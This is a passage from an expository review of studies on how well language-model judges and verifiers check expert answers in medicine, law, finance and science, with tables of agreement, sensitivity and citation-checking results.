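In medicine, *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) compared two models with three pharmacists. The test case was a fictional 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a developing baby, and thinks she may be pregnant. GPT-4o wrote advice for her, then GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, each checked it.

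| | Pharmacists | GPT-4o | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims identified | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Judged true | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Judged mostly true | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Time taken | 18 minutes on average | 42 seconds | 33 minutes |

Ryan and colleagues report 86% agreement between each model and the pharmacists, but both models answered "true" for every claim they checked. If "true" and "mostly true" count as different verdicts, a checker that always answers "true" has a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of zero, however high its raw agreement.

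The disagreements concerned the most important parts of the advice. The pharmacists wanted the woman to stop taking isotretinoin at once, without waiting for a test or an appointment. The advice's conclusion told her to stop immediately, but another passage told her to stop after a positive pregnancy test. GPT-4o missed this contradiction even when asked to look for inconsistencies, and instead suggested additions such as more sensitive pregnancy tests and mental health support. The pharmacists also thought that the advice understated the importance of folic acid during pregnancy. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that these faults might have misled a patient, although a clinician could have corrected them.

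The models did far better on 20 separate statements, mostly about what drugs are for and when they are unsafe. Half were true and half false, so approving everything would have given 50% agreement. GPT-4o matched the pharmacists on all 20. OpenBioLLM matched them on 19, but wrongly rejected the claim that the antihistamine chlorphenamine can relieve allergy symptoms in children as young as one month.

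### The task, the material or the model?

GPT-4o did the checking in the Polish, Korean and pharmacy studies, so the age of the model can't explain why their results differ. It approved three failed legal judgments in the Polish study, caught 97% of wrong answers about fire safety in the Korean study, and classified all 20 drug statements correctly in the pharmacy study. A missing solution can't explain the Polish result either, since GPT-4o had the correct analysis there, just as it had an official reply in the Korean study.

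The difference in agreement most likely comes from the task. A verifier that compares a short answer with an official reply mainly has to detect whether they conflict. A verifier that grades a legal judgment has to follow a long argument and assess whether each provision supports the conclusion. In the pharmacy study, the same model could check isolated facts but missed a problem of timing and emphasis in a longer text. The studies also differed in language and in who did the human grading, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

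Nagl cites a study in which giving the models a sample solution and a grading scheme brought GPT-5's grades closer to those of German examiners but moved GPT-5.1's further from them.

It is harder to tell how much newer models have improved, because the studies set different tasks. GPT-4 chose the better of two pieces of advice, and it agreed with dietitians and psychologists less often than they agreed with one another. The better judges in *PRBench* checked answers against written criteria, which is probably easier, and they agreed with its experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Testing a current model on the 50 pairs of answers that Szymanski and colleagues gave GPT-4 would show how much of the 2024 gap was due to that model.

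More capable models seem better at applying explicit requirements. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* compared judges with human experts on daily drilling-site reports, which software writes from sensor data. Larger judges were more consistent, while smaller ones failed to keep track of numbers and technical terms even with structured criteria. Changing the instructions or how scores were combined still caused large shifts in reliability. In the Thai study, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5 points. However, more capable judges were no closer to the strict examiner's view of the missing section, because that disagreement was about which standard to apply.

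### From exam answers to live use

Agreement on exam answers indicates how well a judge applies a particular standard to similar answers. It can't give the residual error rate in live use, partly because the share of faulty answers will differ. In the Korean study, 28% of the answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the figures would change as follows:

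| | 28% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 88% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Block precision | 72% | 25% |
| Residual error rate | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Kappa falls by half even though users see fewer wrong answers. A low kappa in live use therefore doesn't necessarily mean the verifier has become worse, and kappas from tests with different error rates aren't directly comparable.

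Sensitivity probably won't stay the same either. The Korean judge had an official reply to every question, which it wouldn't have for a new question from a user. Exam questions also include the relevant facts, which users often leave out. In the pharmacy study, the woman's first message mentioned only "acne capsules". When the models were asked what else a medical expert would want to know, GPT-4o's response included a request for details of the medication, but OpenBioLLM's did not.

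An exam grade also combines strengths and weaknesses, so an examinee can lose a few points for one dangerous sentence and still pass. A decision to release an answer, however, may depend on a single fault. The Polish rule on cardinal errors is closer to what a release check should do, because one such error fails the paper regardless of its total score. Nagl doesn't claim that findings about exams apply to legal practice, where the work, the standard and the stakes differ.

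Poor agreement with examiners on exam answers is more informative than good agreement. A verifier that approves answers examiners failed, even when it is given the correct analysis, is unlikely to do better on a client's question without that analysis. Verifiers may agree closely with examiners and still miss the errors that matter to a client.

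## What must a verifier know to judge an expert answer?

A program can check a formal proof without any information about the theorem's subject, because it only has to test whether each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This method can't verify a drug dose, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the dose per kilogram is wrong for the drug.

Checking an accounting answer also requires knowledge of accounting rules. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Abigail, who leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the model has to show the effect on her accounts for 2023. International accounting rules usually treat a lease as an asset and a debt, but they allow a simpler method for low-value items such as telephones. This method spreads the total of $21,000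 evenly over the two years, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. A model that used the usual method could do every calculation correctly and still miss the expected answer. A verifier that lacked the rule for low-value items might approve the model's answer and reject the right one.

### Finance questions with and without a reference answer

The lease question belongs to BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions. Analysts at a financial services company wrote the questions and reference answers, taking about an hour per question. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They found that 15 of the 40 reference answers were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning, and rewrote them.

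Six models each answered all 200 questions. Human graders checked each of the 1,200 answers against the reference answer three times, and failed an answer if any part was wrong. On the finance questions, GPT-4o got 68.1% right and the weakest model, Gemma 2 2B, got 35.0%. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task they marked a single answer as correct or incorrect, and in the other they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The judge received no reference answer, its own answer to the question, or the human one. The table shows how well two of the judges agreed with the human graders, measured by kappa:

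| Judge and task | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing between two answers | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two answers | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, marking one answer | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, marking one answer | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, marking one answer | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
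| Qwen2.5 7B, marking one answer | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o chose between two answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on those it couldn't. Some candidates were GPT-4o's own answers, so the reference probably matched one of the two answers in some pairs, which would exaggerate the drop. But kappa also fell without any reference, from 0.78 to 0.30. The questions GPT-4o got wrong are presumably harder, but a human reference raised its kappa on them to 0.83, so it mainly lacked the right answer.

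Marking a single answer is closer to what a release check does, but the kappas are harder to compare between rows because the share of right answers differs between questions the judge could answer and those it couldn't. This may be why GPT-4o with a human reference seems to mark answers better on questions it got wrong itself.

A weak judge outperformed a strong one when only the weak judge had the right answer. In grading single answers across all the questions, Qwen2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with references it wrote itself.

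Krumdick and colleagues also tested reward models and some cruder methods, such as counting the words an answer shares with the human reference. When choosing between two answers, even the worst judge with a human reference beat all of these. Some judges and reward models without a reference did no better than the cruder methods, which had one.

Verifiers judge answers less well with a wrong reference than with no reference. In one study, researchers changed the final answers in human references to wrong ones, then compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. The wrong references mostly led judges to reject correct answers, although a judge occasionally identified the mistake and overruled the reference. *Judging Against the Reference*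 (2026) also reports that scores are unreliable when a reference conflicts with what the judge has learned.

References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct gave a kappa of 0.61, not clearly lower than the kappa for human-written references. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that experts can check model-written references instead of writing their own. This saves work only when the model's answer is right, because an expert still has to write the reference when it is wrong.

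A chatbot that already had a reference answer to every question could show it to the user, so references are most useful when questions recur. A bank could keep approved answers to common questions and have a verifier check that each newly worded answer agrees with the approved one. A new question has no reference answer, and the bank can't tell in advance whether the verifier could answer it without one.

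### Too generous or too strict

A judge that doesn't know the answer often approves what it reads. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) assessed what judges knew about a task in three languages, then compared their verdicts with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human verdicts on a sample that people had also marked. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency in 12 judges, whose scores clustered near the top of the scale when they rated each answer on its own.

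The models in *No Free Labels* were old when Krumdick and colleagues revised the paper in April 2026. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, on research into perovskite solar cells. Han, Zhou and Yuan used a database of 45,441 experimental devices to compute the answers to 755 questions. Qwen3-14B then answered each question in six set-ups, five of which gave it access to research papers or the database. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right.

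| Judge | Reference answer? | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |

As in the finance test, the weaker judge with a reference did better than the stronger judge without one. Claude tended to make the opposite error from the one Kranti and Vajjala describe, rejecting nearly a third of the right answers and accepting only a ninth of the wrong ones. It would still have been a poor check on answers before release, because four-fifths of the answers were wrong, and so 38% of those it accepted without a reference were wrong.

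Many of these questions require statistics that no model is likely to have memorised, such as a median over dozens or hundreds of papers. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, Claude's kappa was at most 0.09 without the reference and at least 0.90 with it. The experiment therefore shows how a current model performs when it lacks almost all the relevant knowledge, but not how often models lack that much knowledge in medicine, law or finance.

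Current models can presumably answer more of the BFF-Bench questions than GPT-4o could, so they would judge badly on fewer of them. But harder professional questions remain. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on 413 decision tasks for European executives, with specialists grading the answers. GPT-5.5 solved 51.3% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26.9%. Human experts scored 92.4%, but on only 33 of the tasks, which they had written themselves.

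### Recognising an answer without being able to give it

If a model could judge only the questions it can answer, a verifier would have to know at least as much as the generator. One early test came close to supporting this premise. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to difficult questions, with one right answer in each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems and picked the right answer in 64.3% of the pairs. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and picked correctly in 56.6%.

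The results differed by subject, which the averages don't show. All four models in this comparison were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but worse at judging code than at writing it. GPT-4o, for example, picked the right answer in 75.0% of the mathematics pairs and solved 58.9% of the problems. For code, it judged 59.5% of the pairs correctly and solved 73.8% of the problems.

For single facts, recognition is easier than recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight small open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. During training, they tested whether each model could state the fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. The models learned to recognise facts before they could state them. During later training on unrelated material, they also kept the ability to recognise the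 facts longer than the ability to state them.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial models. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. It was much better at checking scores than its own answers would suggest.

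The finance results are consistent with this. A basketball score is a single fact that the model only has to recognise. To judge the lease answer, a verifier has to choose the right accounting method and apply it, and the human graders failed an answer for any mistake along the way. GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer was low, at 0.30, but above zero, so the model had probably recognised something in the right answers.

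How much a verifier must know also depends on the wrong answer. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London". Errors in professional answers are usually more like "London", because the generator favors plausible answers.

### Harder questions and stronger generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effects of the question, the generator and the verifier. They tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Every model then judged a sample of all the models' answers without seeing a reference answer.

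Verifiers recognised right answers more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so that a mistake in their own solution made them reject a right answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A verifier checking a tax adviser's chatbot would therefore wrongly reject a larger share of its right answers on complicated questions than on routine ones.

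The generator's ability mainly affected sensitivity. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators contradict themselves and make arithmetic errors, which a verifier can spot without knowing the answer. Stronger generators might overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so nothing in the text looks wrong.

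The two Qwen models are related, and related models tend to accept each other's mistakes, so this pair may exaggerate the effect. But the same trend appeared with nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. Han and colleagues' results also fit the trend. In the most accurate of their six set-ups, the generator could query the database directly. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from that set-up, but only 6–11% of those from set-ups that searched the text of papers.

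An upgrade to the generator can therefore improve results less than its own error rate suggests. Suppose a firm replaces a generator that makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers with one that makes 80, and its verifier's sensitivity drops from 68% to 17% while its specificity stays at 90%:

| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers per 1,000 | 200 | 80 |
| Caught | 136 | 14 |
| Missed | 64 | 66 |
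| Sound answers stopped | 80 | 92 |
| Block precision | 63% | 13% |
| Residual error rate | 8.2% | 7.4% |

The new generator makes 60% fewer errors, but users see almost as many as before. Staff who review the stopped answers now find seven out of eight sound. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect on fairly easy mathematics problems. Gemma 2 9B trailed the larger Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

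On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving them were also better at judging answers to them. On hard mathematics problems, the average of sensitivity and specificity levelled off at about 65% as models became more capable; guessing would give 50%. On hard problems in the other two areas, it barely rose with ability. A firm that buys a more capable verifier may therefore see little improvement on the questions its staff find hardest.

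### Facts, rules, cases and norms

A verifier can know a lot about a profession and still lack what it needs to judge a particular answer. It most easily learns established facts, such as what a drug does, because many texts in its training data repeat them. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on facts that people write about more or less often. The models did well on the share prices of large American companies and worse on basketball scores, and they never became reliable on winning lottery numbers. Facts about a rare disease or a small country's tax law may be more like the lottery numbers, because few people write about them.

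A verifier may also give a verdict on an answer when it lacks the relevant facts. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, could rarely answer questions about the less familiar facts correctly, and it declined to answer most of them. It declined less often when the researchers asked it to check a proposed answer. Developers can't assume that a verifier will automatically send unfamiliar questions to a person.

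A verifier may also keep accepting an old answer after a rule changes. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues taught their eight models a fact and then retrained them on sentences that replaced the old answer with a new one. The models then gave the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked to check it. The retraining sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was wrong, and news of a changed tax threshold or dosing guideline often omits this too.

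GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of this with the weekly American music charts. They more often accepted a wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later than if it was another song from the top ten. A verifier might likewise approve last year's filing deadline even though it would give the current one if asked directly. For rules that change, having the verifier state the rule first and then compare it with the answer may be safer. That won't help if the rule changed after the verifier's training ended.

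A verifier needs details of the individual case that training cannot supply. A standard dose may be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the verifier can learn about the kidney failure only from the patient's record. In the lease example, the accounting rules permit but do not require the simpler method, so the verifier also needs to know which method the company uses.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether a better judge can make up for missing material. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, had to find claims that a source document didn't support. The best judge's average of sensitivity and specificity was 59% without the source, while the worst judge's was 78% with it. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the answer was that the documents didn't contain enough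 information to tell. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When it also saw the documents, it found a price range in one of them.

A judge that hasn't seen the source can make answers worse if the generator revises them in response to its feedback. When Kumar and colleagues gave a generator feedback from such judges, its final answers to questions were worse than its first drafts.

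Professional norms determine how much a fault matters once the verifier has found it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges with expert graders on students' mathematics solutions. In two of its published cases, the judge correctly identified the student's main error but still gave too many points because the solution seemed on the right track. The experts insisted on the steps the grading scheme required.

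Experts also disagree about norms, as the Thai bar examiners did over answers that omitted the decisive section of the code. In comments published by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, one of the models flagged the omission but still gave credit for the good-faith reasoning. More legal knowledge wouldn't settle whether reasoning without the citation is good enough, so a law firm has to set that standard and give it to the verifier.

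### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

A verifier can be useful even if it is less capable than the generator. By the formula for the residual error rate, a check reduces the share of errors among released answers whenever it stops a larger share of the faulty answers than of the sound ones, which means that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Qwen3-14B only just met this condition when it judged solar-cell answers without a reference. It would have reduced the share of wrong answers from 80% to 75% while discarding 41% of the right ones.

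A weaker verifier can catch many more errors if its mistakes differ from the generator's. Suppose a generator answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a verifier that answers only 70% correctly stops every answer that differs from its own. If their errors are independent, the verifier stops 285 correct answers. It also answers correctly 35 of the 50 questions that the generator got wrong, so it catches those errors. Both models are wrong on the other 15, and if their wrong answers differ on 10 of these, the verifier catches 45 errors in all. The error rate among the answers users see falls from 5% to 0.7%. But only about one in seven of the stopped answers is wrong, so the system needs people who can identify the correct ones.

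In practice, models' errors are correlated. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each recognised or recalled more than 90% of the share prices in Davidson and colleagues' test, but they failed on the same ones more than twice as often as chance would predict. Although Gemini was better overall, GPT-5.4 was right in about 15% of the cases where the two disagreed and one of them was right. Smaller models are less useful for checking larger ones from the same family, because they rarely knew an answer that the larger one had missed. They also lost more of their ability to reject false statements, which a verifier especially needs, than of their ability to accept true ones.

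Training can make up for some of the difference in size. In the *JudgeBench* comparison, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the right one of two GPT-4o answers 62.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o itself and 40.9% for Llama 3.1 8B without the extra training. But the scoring favoured the reward model. An instructed judge had to pick the same answer when the researchers swapped the order, so guessing would be right only about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a reward model, which scores each answer separately.

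Without such training, weak verifiers matched strong ones mainly where neither helped much. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as filters for mathematics answers. The two gave similar results on the easiest and hardest problems and when the strongest models wrote the answers. In these cases, even GPT-4o raised the share of correct answers by no more than about 10 percentage points.

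Weak verifiers gained most when they were given the right answer, as with Qwen2.5 7B on the finance questions and Qwen3-14B on solar cells. Material that is only related to the question helps much less. When Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passages and query results that the generator had used, instead of the reference answer, its kappa rose only from 0.56 to 0.58.

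## Do documents and search make up for what a verifier does not know?

A hospital or law firm has no reference answer to a new question, but it usually has documents that should contain one, such as guidelines, regulations or court opinions. These documents are nearly essential for a verifier in law. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) asked 21 language models to supply legal citations from memory, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. A verifier with a database can look up the case, but it then has to find the right passage, read it correctly and determine whether it still applies.

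### Checking an answer claim by claim

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid built a typical system of this kind in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). GPT-5.4 answers a cardiology question from memory, in six or seven sentences. One answer put the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode, a spell of rapid heartbeat, at 175 beats per minute, but the threshold in the European guideline is 170.

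The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. It labels each claim as a general statement, which a guideline could confirm, or a statement about the patient. Search software then finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each general claim. GPT-4.1-mini reads only those passages and marks the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable, with a one-sentence reason. The software combines the verdicts, and if any claim is refuted, GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer and the check starts again, up to three times. An answer can pass with unverifiable claims in it.

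In *MedSNIP* (2026), the verifier searches again, for up to five rounds, when it finds too little evidence or has low confidence in its verdict. It can use the full answer to work out what a word like "it" refers to, but it is instructed not to treat the answer as evidence. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) search with the question alone, so that a wrong answer can't steer the search towards passages that seem to support it.

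### Supported, true and right for the patient

A "supported" verdict means only that a passage states the claim, and the passage may be wrong or out of date. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) instructs a medical verifier to ignore outside knowledge and report how confident it is in its reading of the evidence, not how likely the claim is to be true. Several passages together can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because papers that report the same trial aren't independent.

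Likewise, "refuted" doesn't always mean false. Masimov and colleagues examined all 606 claims that their verifier refuted in the first round, and a physician confirmed the genuine errors:

| What was behind the refuted claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the verifier misjudged it | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
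| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A claim can be true and supported by a source but still be wrong for the patient. When a question is about an individual patient, the system automatically marks every statement about that person as unverifiable, because a guideline can't contain their data. It can therefore confirm that a guideline recommends a drug for a condition, but not that the patient has the condition. Similarly, a court opinion may support a legal rule that doesn't govern the client's contract.

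### How many errors does a search catch?

Masimov and colleagues ran their system on 160 questions with four search set-ups, three times each. Between 45% and 51% of the claims the system refuted were genuine errors, depending on the set-up. The best results came from searching only the guideline sections that each question was based on. The audit found 59 distinct errors. A single run caught 36–41% of them, and three runs together caught 71–80%.

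The paper reports a genuine error in only 1.7% of final answers. But that figure counts only claims the verifier was still refuting at the end, so it omits errors the verifier accepted. To estimate those, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. The results suggest that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7–6.7%). The system accepted about seven claims per answer, so if the errors were spread independently, roughly one answer in five would contain an accepted error.

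By the same estimate, the verifier missed about 450 errors and caught 284, a sensitivity of just under 40%. All five errors the physician found were near misses, including the threshold of 175 beats per minute, which appeared in two answers. Masimov and colleagues note that a program comparing numbers and recommendation wording with the guideline would have caught four of the five.

Rewriting also introduced errors. Of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still refuted in final answers, 17 came from rewriting. When the verifier refutes a correct statement, the generator is instructed to fix it and may make it wrong. The audit found 75 distinct correct claims that the verifier had refuted through its own mistake, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors.

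This system had a small, carefully prepared set of guidelines. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested a much broader search, through 30.3 million passages from medical papers and textbooks. Clinicians had marked the false statements in chatbots' answers about mental health and prenatal care, and several clinicians double-checked the subset used for the main comparisons. With the best of four search methods, GPT-5.4 refuted 25.6% of the false statements. On SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research articles, the same combination refuted 81% of the false claims. The collection contained most of the passages needed to check SciFact's claims, but nobody knows whether it contains the evidence needed to check a chatbot's answer.

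GPT-5.4 caught no more errors when it used eight times as many words of reasoning, and it caught fewer (15–17%) when it searched Google or Google Scholar instead of the fixed collection. A better search method mostly increased approvals. Compared with a widely used medical search model, the best method cut "no evidence" verdicts from 26% to 8% of claims and raised "supported" verdicts from 65% to 78%, but raised "refuted" verdicts only from 5% to 7%.

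A passage can be about the right subject and still not settle the claim. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an answer recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen for adults, but the passage gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search method were of high quality by their criteria, which include covering the right population and directly supporting or contradicting the claim.

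How the software treats uncertain verdicts matters more than the choice of search method. When Huang and colleagues also counted verdicts of "no evidence" and "conflicting evidence" as flags, sensitivity rose from 25.6% to 55.8%, while the share of flags that were correct fell only from 56% to 47%. In that test, a system that let those claims through would have missed more than half of the errors it could have flagged.

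Huang and colleagues conclude that searching and then verifying has fundamental limits in medicine, which is a strong claim to base mainly on one set of clinician-marked answers. But Masimov and colleagues' verifier also appears to have missed most errors even though it had the relevant guidelines, so missing documents can't be the only reason verifiers miss errors.

Documents help the generator as well as the verifier, so better final answers don't prove that the verifier works. In *VeReaFine*, Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues (2025) gave a small generator passages that a verifier had selected, then had the verifier check the generator's draft against them. On one type of medical question, the answers identified 75% of the necessary reasoning steps, compared with 51% for the same generator without this system. Phasook and colleagues didn't test the generator with documents but no verifier,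 so the documents alone may account for much of the gain.

### Checking each step before the next

A verifier can also check the reasoning while the generator is still writing. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tested this on general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. The generator writes one fact at a time, and a trained verifier based on Qwen3-8B compares each fact with ten supplied passages. If the passages don't support it, the verifier explains the error and suggests a correction before the generator continues.

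The external verifier raised average accuracy across five small generators from 76.7% to 85.6%. When the generators checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell to 75.2%. With two stronger generators, tested on a smaller sample, the external verifier added about 3 percentage points.

Kwon and colleagues also removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to recognise missing evidence and write a search query for it. Accuracy was 44.9% with the incomplete passages and 85.8% after the search. A small verifier can therefore learn to recognise a gap, at least under favourable conditions. The missing fact was always somewhere in the searchable collection, which a hospital or law firm can't assume, and the researchers had excluded questions whose answers they couldn't trace through the passages.

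### Real cases that don't support the argument

Lawyers cite a court opinion, and often an exact page, to support a statement. A database lookup can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but not that a real case fails to support the argument. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether judge models could detect this second kind of error. Verma left some citations from court opinions and legal briefs intact, and in others substituted a different case or changed only the page number. Verma gave the models the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page.

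The table shows four of the fourteen configurations, tested on court opinions:

| Judge | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The judges missed at least 39% of the wrong pages even though they were given those pages. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the same topic as the statement. Telling them to check that the cited page itself supported the statement raised the share caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also increased false alarms. Some of the misses may not be errors, because a neighbouring page can support the same statement. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in 84–88% of the cases they checked.

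In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well models could find faulty citations by searching legal databases themselves. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs and added flawed case summaries written by language models. In all, a quarter of the citations were faulty. GPT-5 took about 15 steps per excerpt and caught 84.4% of the faulty citations, including 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Its F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that only about four in ten of its flags were right.

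Liu and colleagues attribute some of the failures to restricted access to legal data and page numbers. When a search finds nothing, the case may be invented, or it may be in a commercial database that the verifier can't open. If the verifier reports both as "not found", the lawyer has to work out which it was.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for clinical guidelines in which the generator must cite the source section and quote its exact wording for every claim, so an ordinary program can check whether the quotation appears in the source. The verifier still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim, which was the hard part in Verma's test.

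### When a judge overrules the reference

A judge given the right document may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen judges on four sets of general questions. It replaced the correct reference answer with a different one and told the judges to grade candidate answers only against the reference. Half the candidates matched the replacement. A judge that followed the instruction would have been as accurate as with the original reference.

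GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was replaced with another chosen at random, which is no better than rejecting every answer. With plausible replacements, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the reference. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instruction to grade against the reference but tended not to when it conflicted with what they had learned.

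Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 to 34 percentage points. Asking it to reason first helped when the replacements were plausible, but increased the loss to 66 points when they were random. The newer GPT-5 lost less than 3 points in every test, so this problem may be shrinking.

When a judge checks answers before release, ignoring an absurd reference could protect users from a corrupted file. The danger is that a judge with outdated knowledge will also ignore a correct reference. The losses were greatest for facts that never change and smallest for facts that change quickly, so a judge may accept a new exchange rate but ignore a change to a dose limit that had stood for decades. However, wrong references did mislead the judges on the finance questions in the previous section, perhaps because the judges had no firm answers of their own.

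### When a judge follows an incomplete record

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found the opposite failure. They tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an outdated technical standard for the internet. The publisher of these standards records exactly which one replaced which.

The test used 48 cases in which a new standard replaced an old one. Each case had a question about which document specified a technology on a given date. The faulty answer cited the old standard for a date after its replacement had appeared. One correct answer cited the new standard. A second, the date control, cited the old standard for a date before the new one existed, to detect judges that object to any old document. A third, the decoy, cited a different standard that a later document had amended but not replaced.

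The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentences saying that one had replaced the other, so they had to infer it. In most conditions they also received a line from an amendment record that gave the cited document's status. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

With a correct record, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record, with no language model, would have caught all 48 without a false alarm, so this result says little about the judges. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, which now listed 24 outdated standards as in force. A lookup catches none of those 24, but a judge could still catch them by reading the texts:

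| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

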